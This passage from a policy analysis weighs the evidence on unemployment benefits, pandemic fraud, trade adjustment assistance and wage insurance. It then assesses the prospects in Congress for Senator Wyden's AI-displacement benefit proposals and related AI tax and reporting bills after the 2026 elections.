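Risk aversion measures how much people dislike swings in their spending, and economists often set it at 2. If job loss cuts spending by 20 percent, the left side is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. That is more than the elasticity of 0.34, so higher benefits would be worth their cost. If spending falls by only 10 percent, the left side is 0.20 and benefits are already too high.

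Using a fuller version of this formula, Cohen and Ganong calculate that US benefits should replace 28 percent of wages. Without the correction for publication bias, the figure would have been close to zero. The typical claimant in every state gets more than 28 percent, and Wyden's 75 percent is far higher.

This is the best evidence against his formula, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. With a risk aversion of 4, a 10 percent fall in spending would justify higher benefits too. The formula also counts benefits only as insurance for the person who lost the job. It leaves out how they help local businesses in a recession, when many customers lose their incomes at once.

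### Extra weeks in the Great Recession

Before the 2007–2009 recession, all but two states paid benefits for at most 26 weeks. During the recession, the maximum rose to 99 weeks in most states, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Unemployment Insurance Extension During Great Recession Did Not Destroy Jobs*. States reached their maximums at different times, so researchers could measure how longer benefits affected total employment.

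The economist Christopher Boone and three colleagues compared neighboring counties across state borders where the two states offered different numbers of weeks of benefits. They found no significant effect on employment. Their most precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 0.32 percentage points in the share of people with jobs, or roughly 800,000 jobs nationwide. Coglianese, then at Harvard, found that the extensions may have increased employment growth. His estimates ruled out substantial harm, but not zero effect.

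Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman disagreed strongly, calculating in 2015 that ending the extensions had created about 1.8 million jobs in 2014. Boone's group reran the studies that found large effects and traced much of the disagreement to differences in statistical technique and data, as Equitable Growth's *Do extended U.S. unemployment insurance benefits reduce employment?* explains. The studies with large effects used local employment figures that come partly from a model, while Boone's group used counts from unemployment insurance records, which are safer to rely on.

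Comparing border counties has its own weakness. In *How Much Did Extended Unemployment Insurance Increase Unemployment?*, Furth pointed out that if many people commute across the border, the two counties share one labor market, so benefits on one side affect both. If few people commute, the counties may be too different to compare. Furth worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but his criticism applies equally to the studies that found large job losses, since Hagedorn's group also used border counties.

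Longer benefits probably do less harm in a recession, when jobseekers outnumber openings. If a town has 100 jobseekers and 60 openings, and ten people stop looking, the other 90 can still fill all 60 jobs. In a boom with 110 openings, the same ten people would leave ten more jobs empty. Benefits also help unemployed people keep spending at shops that might otherwise lay off staff.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Cohen and Ganong found only five studies that measured effects on a whole labor market, and their results did not differ systematically from those of studies of individual workers. Even so, the research gives more support to lengthening benefits as unemployment rises than to offering 78 weeks at all times. The 2025 bill took the first approach, with 13 extra weeks at 5.5 percent unemployment and 13 more at each of 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 percent.

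### Extra dollars in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment to bring the average worker's benefits up to full pay. Because the amount was the same for everyone, about three-quarters of eligible workers could collect more than they had earned. If high benefits strongly discourage work, the effect should have been clearest then.

*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong et al., 2024) uses bank account data to track unemployed people as the supplement started, expired and resumed at $300. Their spending rose and fell sharply with the payments, but the rate at which they found jobs changed little.

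A second test came in June 2021, when 22 states ended the federal benefits early, hoping to push people back to work. Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, compared workers there with people who had been unemployed for just as long in states that kept paying. By early August, the results in the states that stopped were:

- The share of these workers on benefits was 35 percentage points lower.
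- The share with jobs was 4.4 points higher.
- Average benefits were $278 a week lower, while average earnings were only $14 a week higher.
- Spending was $145 a week lower.

Withdrawing unemployment benefits led about one person to find work for every eight who lost them, but new wages replaced only 5 percent of the lost income.

These results may not apply to a permanent increase in benefits. People knew the supplement would end soon, so it made sense to take a lasting job. Many also lacked child care or feared catching COVID-19, and changing the payment would not have solved either problem. The pandemic studies show that even very large temporary payments need not stop people from working when the economy is in trouble. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a benefit of 75 percent of wages when unemployment is 4 percent.

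### Pandemic fraud and whether Wyden's bill would repeat it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimates that the pandemic programmes also lost $100 billion to $135 billion to fraud, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023. The GAO sampled payments and used a statistical model of fraud risks, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The Labor Department thinks this method overstates the losses, but does not deny that fraud was rampant early on.

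The range is more complete than GAO's earlier estimate of $60 billion, which applied the lower end of the regular programme's fraud rate to all spending. The range also covers fraud in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the programme for people outside the regular system. AEI's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* identifies this addition as a key reason for the increase.

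Preventing fraud matters much more than trying to recover the money afterwards, because states found and recovered little of what was stolen. They identified $55.8 billion in overpayments and classed $5.3 billion of that as fraud, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. By May 2023 they had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1% of what GAO thinks was stolen.

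According to GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding*, record demand and the rush to pay people raised the risk of fraud. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was also vulnerable because it lacked employer records and checked identities late. The $600 supplement made fraud far more profitable, since a false claim worth $250 a week now paid $850.

Wyden's jobseeker allowance would share some of these features. The table compares the pandemic programme with the allowance in the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, using the bill text from Senator Bennet's office.

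| | Pandemic Unemployment Assistance in 2020 | Jobseeker allowance in the 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | Days or weeks | Regulations within three months of enactment |
| Employer records to check | Often none | Often none |
| Identity checks | Required only from December | None in the allowance section, though the Labor Department would set standards |
| Proof of job search | Many states suspended it | Claimants keep a record and show it on request |
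| Proof of past income | Self-reported at first | Needed only for a higher payment when unemployment is high |
| Flat weekly supplement | $600 until July | None |
| Who pays | Federal government | Federal government |

The bill would remove the rush and the large supplement, probably the two worst problems, but it would leave the one that is hardest to fix, the lack of employer records. A job-search record proves little if nobody checks it. Lying to get the allowance would be a federal crime, but the threat of prosecution did not stop criminal gangs in 2020.

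Congress could write identity checks into the allowance instead of leaving them to the Labor Department, but a thief with the real claimant's details could pass a simple check. Evermore, who surveyed several states about fraud, found that thieves set up fake employers, collect personal details from job applications and use them to take over real people's claims.

Strict rules can also hurt honest people. During the pandemic, some states misunderstood the rules and raised their minimum payment every quarter. Workers then faced demands to repay the excess. The 2025 bill would have required states to waive repayment when the claimant had not committed fraud and repayment would be unfair.

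The pandemic also showed the risks of improvising aid. In August 2020 President Trump announced an extra $400 a week, with states to pay a quarter of it. The states had no money to contribute, and the administration then let them count regular benefits as their share. Fewer than half the states had started paying before the programme ran out of money in early September.

### What Trade Adjustment Assistance did for displaced workers

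Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest precedent for Wyden's transition wages. It paid to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to imports and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. The program's two best-known evaluations reached opposite conclusions.

In a 2012 study for the Labor Department, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program Under the 2002 Amendments*, Schochet and colleagues matched participants with similar unemployed people from the same areas who were not in the programme. Participants worked and earned less than these people during the first two years, when many were in class, and still earned less in the fourth year. After including the programme's costs, the researchers estimated a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant.

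Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, estimated the programme's effect by comparing similar groups of laid-off factory workers who received different decisions on whether they qualified. The decisions differed because some Labor Department investigators were much more lenient than others. In census records on 300,000 workers, those approved earned about $50,000 more over ten years, partly because more of them were working.

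Hyman's method is more convincing about cause and effect because workers could not choose their investigator. People who sign up for years of retraining may have worse prospects than people who don't, in ways that the matching in the Labor Department's study can't account for. The two studies also cover different periods. Many participants in the Labor Department's study finished training around the time of the Great Recession, and four years may be too short to make up the earnings they lost while training.

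The $50,000 leaves out what the government spent, so it is not a net gain to society. The yearly gain also faded, and by the tenth year approved workers were earning no more than the others.

Training is an especially risky investment for older workers. Someone who gives up a year in a $35,000 job to train for one that pays $40,000 needs seven years in the new job to make up the lost wages, before counting tuition. That may suit a 30-year-old, but a 58-year-old would be near retirement before breaking even.

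Evermore, who is wary of long courses, cites two former Labor Department officials, Stephen Wandner and David Balducchi, who argue that the Employment Service helps people find work more cheaply than training does. This works only if some employer still wants the skills a worker already has. For example, an adviser might show a laid-off claims handler in an afternoon that a hospital billing office needs the same skills, while retraining would take a year.

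The evidence suggests that transition wages should support training only in occupations where employers are hiring. The October draft limits the payments to people displaced by AI, but that restriction does not identify who would benefit from a course.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays less than their old one. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Congress briefly raised both dollar limits after the Great Recession.

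| Old pay | New pay | Half the difference per year | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $34,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| $45,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $80,000 | $48,000 | $16,000 | $10,000, because of the limit |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | None, because the new job pays too much | $0 |

Wage insurance pays people only once they start work, so it encourages them to take a job soon. Unemployment benefits discourage this because they stop when someone returns to full-time work.

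The strongest study, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, compares trade-displaced workers who were just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with others who were slightly too young. People who lose jobs at 49 and 50 are much alike, so a sudden jump in employment at the age limit is probably due to the insurance. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. The economists calculated that the scheme paid for itself, since the government collected more tax and paid out less in unemployment benefits.

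That is an unusually good result for a labor program, but it comes only from workers near 50 who had lost their jobs to imports. In the 1990s, a Canadian experiment called the Earnings Supplement Project randomly offered some displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months, but the offer did little to speed up their return to work.

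Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants national wage insurance for people displaced by AI. Its *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) would give temporary federal payments to workers "over a certain age" who have to take a lower-paid job, such as a 56-year-old whose job is automated. The plan does not specify the minimum age, the share of lost pay it would replace, how long payments would last or what the program would cost.

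Those details would determine whom the plan helped. Under the old trade limits, an accountant whose salary fell from $90,000 to $60,000 would get nothing, although well-paid office workers are among the people AI may displace. A higher limit would cover the accountant, but public money would also go to people who still earn a reasonable salary.

Third Way would also require that AI caused the drop in pay. That would again require proof of why a job disappeared, which the trade programme established through slow group investigations. A wage insurance scheme open to any displaced older worker would be simpler but would cost more, unless it paid for itself, as the trade version apparently did.

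Horwitz and Moller would add wage insurance to unemployment benefits rather than replace them. They would also set a national minimum benefit, widen eligibility and extend payments automatically when layoffs rise, much as Wyden would.

### If whole occupations disappear

Third Way expects AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which destroyed some jobs and created others. If so, the existing evidence should apply fairly well, because displaced workers would need income for a while and then there would be work for them.

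Equitable Growth is more doubtful, because unemployment insurance was designed for temporary losses of income. If warehouses, ports and delivery firms automated their planning at once, thousands of logistics workers with similar skills would compete for the same few openings. Longer benefits would give them more time to look but wouldn't create more jobs that use those skills.

The recession studies suggest that longer benefits do little harm when there are too few jobs to go round, and that would still be true for displaced logistics workers. But after a recession, employers hire again for many of the same kinds of work. If a logistics planner spends a year waiting for an old job that never returns, the extra weeks of benefits may delay a move to other work that gets harder with time. The planner might instead use those weeks to retrain, which would make them much more valuable than in an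 ordinary downturn. The studies don't show which response would be more common.

The trigger for extended benefits is unemployment across a whole state or the country, so they would not start if AI eliminated one occupation while other employers kept hiring. A state with 5 million workers could lose all 25,000 of its claims-handling jobs, and its unemployment rate would rise by only half a percentage point. Under Wyden's standards, the claims handlers would get 26 weeks of benefits, the same as someone between jobs in a growing field.

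The 2025 bill would have partly addressed this by also starting extended benefits when the average national unemployment rate rose half a point above its lowest level in the previous year. If the low was 4.0 percent, workers would get 13 extra weeks of benefits once the rate reached 4.5 percent. This trigger would respond to a sudden national shock but not to job losses that were gradual or confined to one state.

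Trade Adjustment Assistance is a better guide to AI layoffs than the recession studies, because factories that closed under pressure from imports often stayed closed. Hyman found that in the hardest-hit regions, the programme made workers more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs, so people can adapt to a permanent loss if they get enough help. But a former textile worker could retrain for office work, which imports did not threaten, whereas AI could shrink several of the occupations that workers would retrain for at the same time. The gains from trade retraining took ten years to fade, and a new skill might lose its value to AI sooner.

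Wage insurance would still encourage people to return to work, but two years of payments would cover little of a permanent drop in pay. A worker whose annual pay fell from $80,000 to $48,000 would lose $320,000 over ten years. The trade version would have paid that worker $10,000, or about 3 percent of the loss. Wage insurance would pay nothing if AI left no suitable jobs.

Equitable Growth still wants Congress to improve unemployment insurance, alongside retraining and other policies. Areas with low benefits could suffer most if AI job losses were concentrated there, because local businesses would lose more of their customers' spending. That is a reason to set a national minimum benefit, even if unemployment insurance cannot solve the larger problem.

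The research is least informative about people who never get a first job. Studies of benefits cover claimants, nearly all of whom have worked before, and studies of trade aid cover laid-off workers. Equitable Growth notes that people who can't get into a weak job market earn less and advance more slowly for years afterwards. An allowance of $250 a week would help them pay for food and rent, but nobody has tested whether it would also prevent these long-term effects.

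## What chance the bills have

In the spring of 2026 Congress was doing little to prepare for AI layoffs. The New York Times reported on 5 May that efforts to upgrade unemployment insurance had "gained little momentum", even though economists with different views on the size of the threat agreed that the federal safety net was not ready for it. Wyden was then working on income support for displaced workers who were retraining, which became the transition wages in his October draft.

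The 2025 budget act had moved policy the other way, making it harder for people without jobs to get food aid or Medicaid. Aviva Aron-Dine, who directs the Hamilton Project at Brookings, told the paper that people were discussing a basic income in the abstract while in "the real-world conversation" the government was making benefits more restrictive.

Since then Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. That will make it much easier for their bills to get hearings and votes, but only a little easier for them to become law, because President Trump can veto them until January 2029. A bill to collect better data on AI layoffs has the best chance. New taxes on AI and Wyden's full benefit package have very little chance in the next two years unless unemployment rises sharply.

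### Why reform failed after the pandemic

Wyden helped lead an earlier effort to expand unemployment insurance permanently after the pandemic. It failed even though Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022.

Congress did not create a permanent system partly because of timing. When claims surged in March 2020, Evermore recalls, it was too late to consider sweeping changes, so Congress passed temporary programmes. In March 2021 Democrats extended these until September. By the time Congress could have considered a permanent system, the emergency was fading. Unemployment fell from 14.8 percent in April 2020 to 3.9 percent in December 2021, and many employers complained that they could not find workers.

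The temporary programmes also damaged the case for permanent ones. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance showed that the government could pay gig workers, but it became better known for fraud. Efforts by some Democrats to make gig workers permanently eligible never won much support, according to The New York Times. Several states went in the opposite direction, including Kentucky and Iowa, which cut how many weeks they pay benefits.

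The Senate was split 50–50, so any large budget bill that Republicans opposed needed every Democrat's vote. Unemployment reform also competed with child care, climate and health spending, and Democrats left it out of the large budget bills they wrote in those years.

Wyden tried again in October 2023, when he chaired the Senate Finance Committee and could set its agenda. The committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) announced a plan that included a permanent benefit for self-employed people. But Republicans had taken the House by then, and the bill lacked the votes to become law.

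Fear of AI could solve the timing problem, because it has drawn attention to unemployment insurance while few people are losing their jobs. That gives states time to prepare, but it also lets opponents say there is no emergency.

### The steps to becoming law

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. This would set Wyden back very little, since his unemployment bill and data center tax are still drafts. It would be a bigger setback for the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add AI statements to layoff notices and had a subcommittee hearing in July. There is no sign that any of the other main bills has had a hearing, or that a committee has voted on any of them or put one in a larger bill.

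A committee in each chamber normally has to approve a bill before the full chamber votes on it. The Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee handle unemployment insurance and taxes. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so Wyden and Kelly would need either a House version of their taxes or a House tax bill that the Senate could add them to.

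A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, but in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table shows how many Republican senators Democrats would need in January if Democrats held 51 seats and stayed united, and every senator voted.

| Type of vote | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
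| Bill under the special budget procedure | 51 | 0 |
| Most other bills | 60 | 9 |
| Overriding a veto | 67 | 16 |

Even in the scenario in the first row, if one Democrat voted no, the vote would be a 50–50 tie, which Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, could break.

### What a simple majority could pass

The special procedure is called budget reconciliation. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution, which tells committees how much to change spending or revenue. The committees then write a bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority after limited debate. The resolution does not need the president's signature, but he can veto the bill.

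Republicans used this procedure for the 2025 budget act. In April 2026 they started another such bill to fund the Department of Homeland Security for three years, after what they called a 110-day Democratic shutdown (Capitol Releases, 2026). Democrats could use it in 2027, but only for measures that mainly concern the budget. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the rules, judges these objections, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep a provision that breaks the rule.

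The AI bills would fare very differently under this test:

| Proposal | Could it pass by a simple majority? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on data centers, tokens or advertising | Probably | They raise federal revenue |
| Jobseeker allowance and transition wages | Probably, with limits on borrowing | They are federal spending |
| Full federal funding of extended benefits | Probably, with the same limits | It moves costs from states to the federal budget |
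| A 26-week minimum and 75 percent wage replacement | Uncertain | They are mainly rules for states |
| Reports on AI layoffs | Almost certainly not | They hardly affect the budget |
| Tax credit for AI training | Probably, with the same limits | It reduces federal revenue |

The minimum standards in title I of Wyden's bill would be the hardest part to include in a reconciliation bill. States pay for regular benefits, but the money passes through a federal trust fund, so higher payments would show up in the federal budget. But Republicans could argue that the real purpose was to change state law. In 2021 the parliamentarian kept a $15 minimum wage out of a reconciliation bill, even though it would have changed both federal spending and revenue. If she ruled the same way here, Florida could keep paying $275 a week for 12 weeks while the jobseeker allowance went ahead.

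A reconciliation bill also cannot add to deficits after the period the budget resolution covers, usually ten years. Suppose the jobseeker allowance cost $20 billion a year and a data center tax raised $15 billion. Congress could borrow the other $5 billion a year for ten years if the resolution allowed it, but not in year 11. Congress would then have to raise the tax, shrink the allowance or let it expire. Wyden's two drafts would therefore work better combined in one bill.

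### What the elections changed

When Wyden released his draft, Blake wrote that it might face long odds in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Eight days after that article appeared, voters removed this obstacle by giving Democrats a net gain of four Senate seats, enough for a majority of at least 51–49 (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026). Democrats also took the House (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). St. George, in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory* (2026), called the result a major challenge to Trump's agenda.

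Wyden, the Finance Committee's senior Democrat and its chair until January 2025, is in line to lead it again. Democrats still have to decide their committee posts for the new Congress. If he gets the job, he can hold hearings on his own bill and ask the Congressional Budget Office what it would cost. Mike Crapo, the current chair, could stay on as the senior Republican.

Democrats would also take control of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which handles the reporting bills. Bernie Sanders, the senior member on their side, would probably become chair. He wants far more than reports, including public ownership of half the stock of large AI companies. He could treat the reporting bills as an easy first step, or decide they are too weak to be worth the committee's time.

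Most of the main Senate sponsors were not up for election this year. The terms of Wyden, Kelly and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, run until January 2029, and Elizabeth Warren's runs until 2031. Michael Bennet's term also runs until 2029, but he entered the race for governor of Colorado and would leave the Senate if he took that office. Josh Hawley, who sponsors the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require quarterly reports, remains in the Senate. So do Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Maggie Hassan, who sponsor the PREPARE Act. The other sponsors of the reporting bills, Mark Warner, Jon Husted and John Hickenlooper, were up for election, as was every member of the House.

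Schumer was not among the sponsors when Wyden introduced the earlier version in 2025. His support matters more than an ordinary cosponsor's because, if he leads the new majority, he will largely decide which bills reach the Senate floor and could reserve time for this one.

### Chances for better benefits

Wyden's bill will probably get a hearing in 2027 and could get a committee vote. It would then need nine Republicans to reach 60 votes, and no Republican has sponsored either the October draft or the 2025 bill. Democrats could put parts of it in a reconciliation bill, but Trump would still have to sign it.

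The president has not taken a public position on the draft, though his advisers have shown little interest in larger benefits. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, told reporters that AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them, according to The New York Times. When the paper asked about updating the safety net, Pierre Yared, acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, warned against anything that could "hamper the amount of innovation". A tax on AI to pay for longer unemployment benefits might slow innovation, though the benefits themselves would not obviously do so.

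A sudden rise in unemployment could quickly change the bills' chances. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96–0 for the relief act that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and Trump signed it. If AI or a recession put millions of people out of work in 2027, Republicans might again vote for extra help. But a Congress acting in a hurry would probably choose temporary payments again, because most states would need months or years to apply Wyden's permanent standards.

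A smaller bill, based on the framework for improving administration that Wyden and Crapo once agreed on, is more likely to pass in normal times. It would not raise a Florida worker's benefits, but it could help the state pay people on time in the next crisis. It would also fix some of the weaknesses that critics of a jobseeker allowance point to.

Otherwise, supporters of higher benefits may have to wait for a new president in 2029. Even then they would need a majority in both chambers, and unemployment reform would again compete with everything else the party wanted to do.

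### Chances for AI layoff reports

The reporting bills have Republican sponsors in the Senate, unlike the benefit and tax bills. They cost little, and Congress can pass them without settling the argument about benefits. Hawley and Banks would be two of the nine Republicans that Democrats need. The administration is studying AI's effects on jobs through its own Workforce Hub, so a veto of a bill that paid for better statistics would be surprising.

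The PREPARE Act looks more likely to pass than the Clarity Act. It has had a hearing, its protection for good-faith estimates gives employers less to fear, and its surveys and research are harder to oppose than new duties for companies. Congress could also pass the surveys and research without the layoff statements, which would leave employers free to say nothing about AI.

Bipartisan support does not guarantee a vote. The Senate saves time by passing many minor bills by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. The Associated Press' *Emboldened Senate Democrats block even bipartisan bills in hardball approach* (2026) described how Democrats were doing so last summer to put pressure on Trump. Republicans could do the same if Democrats held the majority.

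The sponsors might therefore attach a reporting bill to a funding bill or another bill that Congress has to pass. In August the Senate approved a stopgap measure to keep the government open beyond the elections, WLRN (2026) reported, and Congress will need more funding bills in 2027. The sponsors could also add their bill to the general AI bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted in June, but that bill is long and has many disputed parts, so it could take years to pass.

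Democrats will also have to decide whether to add fines for false reports, which would fix one of the Clarity Act's main weaknesses but might drive away the Republicans they need.

### Chances for taxes and training credits

In 2027, a House majority and 51 united senators could pass Casar's tax on AI services or Wyden's data center tax through reconciliation. Trump would almost certainly veto either tax. His administration has tried to encourage AI investment. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* reported in August that Republicans argue slowing data center construction would help China in the AI race.

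A vote could still help Democrats, because they would first have to agree on rates and exemptions, and the Congressional Budget Office would have to estimate the revenue. Members could then campaign on a finished plan in 2028. In June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) described the party's AI bills as an early sign of what companies could face from a Democratic Congress.

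Republicans might agree to some narrower changes. If the two parties wrote a tax bill together and needed money to pay for it, they could end opportunity zone tax breaks for data centers, which wouldn't require a new tax on AI. That would raise much less than Wyden wants, and Congress could spend the money on something unrelated to workers.

The employer tax credit for AI training has a better chance of passing because it has a sponsor from each party, Gottheimer and Lawler, and would cut companies' taxes. It could become part of a larger package of business tax breaks that both parties supported. Congress could therefore pass the proposal that does the least for people who have already lost their jobs.

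### Disagreements among Democrats

Democrats have not agreed on what to do with their majority. In August, NOTUS counted about half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI, and Roll Call wrote a month later that the party was still trying to define a clear position.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether to tax data centers or stop building them. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want to halt new construction until Congress passes safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Wyden doesn't intend his tax to stop construction, and he has a reason to want more of it, since the tax would raise more for aid to workers as data centers' receipts grew. Suppose those receipts were $500 billion a year and would reach $800 billion in five years if companies kept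 building. A 3 percent tax would raise $15 billion a year now and $24 billion a year then. If a halt kept receipts at $500 billion, the government would have $9 billion less for workers in that fifth year.

Other Democrats start from different complaints:

- Representative Ro Khanna of California wants to let communities block data centers whose owners do not invest locally.
- Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona would end tax breaks for data centers and deal with the cost of upgrading power grids for them.
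- Warren wants to tax the energy that data centers use.

These plans respond mainly to electricity bills and local disruption. Their sponsors could support unemployment benefits too, but they might want to spend any new revenue on something else. Progressives were already proposing rival taxes, on targets from tokens to energy, in June, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

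The party also has to choose between paying unemployed people and hiring them. Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts has reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, with locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour (Main Street Independent, *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee*, 2026). The resolution would not create any jobs itself. A full-time job at that wage pays $52,000 a year, so $10 billion would cover the wages of about 190,000 people for a year. The same money would pay a jobseeker allowance of $250 a week for a year to about 770,000 people, four times as many, but they would not get the work experience or decent income that a job would provide.

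Kelly tries to avoid this choice by including both higher benefits and paid service jobs. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists supporters ranging from the president of the American Federation of Teachers to Gina Raimondo, who leads the business-backed training group RAISE US. A broad plan can attract more groups, but it needs more money, and the groups might split once Congress had to cut the plan.

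The disagreements over unemployment insurance itself are less serious. Sanders co-sponsored Wyden's 2025 bill, and Warren sponsors the October draft while promoting her own tax. Democrats could probably agree on better benefits more easily than on how to pay for them.

Presidential politics may make compromise harder. NOTUS names Khanna and Gallego as possible 2028 candidates, and each would have a reason to keep a separate plan. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist who worked in the Biden White House, told NOTUS that "we have to figure out what we are for fast", or Republicans would take the issue.

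### Republicans who want to act

Some Republicans in Congress, including Hawley and Banks, want the government to measure AI's effect on jobs, while others see no need to act yet. The White House has mostly dismissed the threat to jobs, although in April Trump asked the Labor Department to review federal retraining so that it would serve emerging industries.

Concern about China does not divide these groups on counting AI layoffs, because a company can report its layoffs without slowing its research. Hawley could support a count and still oppose a tax on data centers. Supporting a count also does not make a Republican likely to vote for Wyden's benefits. Someone who thinks nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated might want several years of data first.

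Supporters of AI have a political reason to help displaced workers sooner. Jacob Leibenluft of Equitable Growth told The New York Times that failing to help people who lost jobs to imports had weakened public support for free trade. If AI causes similar losses, voters could turn against the industry and demand much stricter limits. This argument might appeal to Republicans who want rapid AI development, but no party leader has yet used it to support larger unemployment benefits.

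### What voters say

Polls show that Americans are worried about AI and want help for workers. They say much less about which bill people would support.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | How important it is to protect workers in the age of AI | Nearly 80% said "extremely" or "very" important |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Building data centers near them | 7 in 10 opposed it |
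| Gallup, 2026 | Whether AI does "more harm than good" | 39% said it does, up from 31% in 2025 |

Blake reported the first result and NOTUS the other two. The AP-NORC question is the most relevant, but it does not mention a policy or a cost. A senator can claim to be protecting workers by voting for either a training credit or 78 weeks of benefits.

Opposition to data centers is strong, but much of it has little to do with jobs. Mitch Jones of the advocacy group Food & Water Action told NOTUS that environmental and energy concerns were the main cause, and that taxes alone would be "completely inadequate". Someone who opposes a data center because of noise or higher electricity bills may not be satisfied if its owner pays for unemployment benefits in another state.

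Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said AI could be the dominant issue in the next presidential election, according to PYMNTS. Mallory McMorrow, who proposed a tax on companies that use AI while running for the Senate in Michigan, said voters were bringing up AI more often at her events.

Wyden would learn more from a poll that included the costs. Pollsters could ask whether people would accept higher payroll taxes on their employers in return for 26 weeks of benefits at 75 percent of their pay, or higher prices for AI services in return for an allowance for graduates who cannot find a first job.
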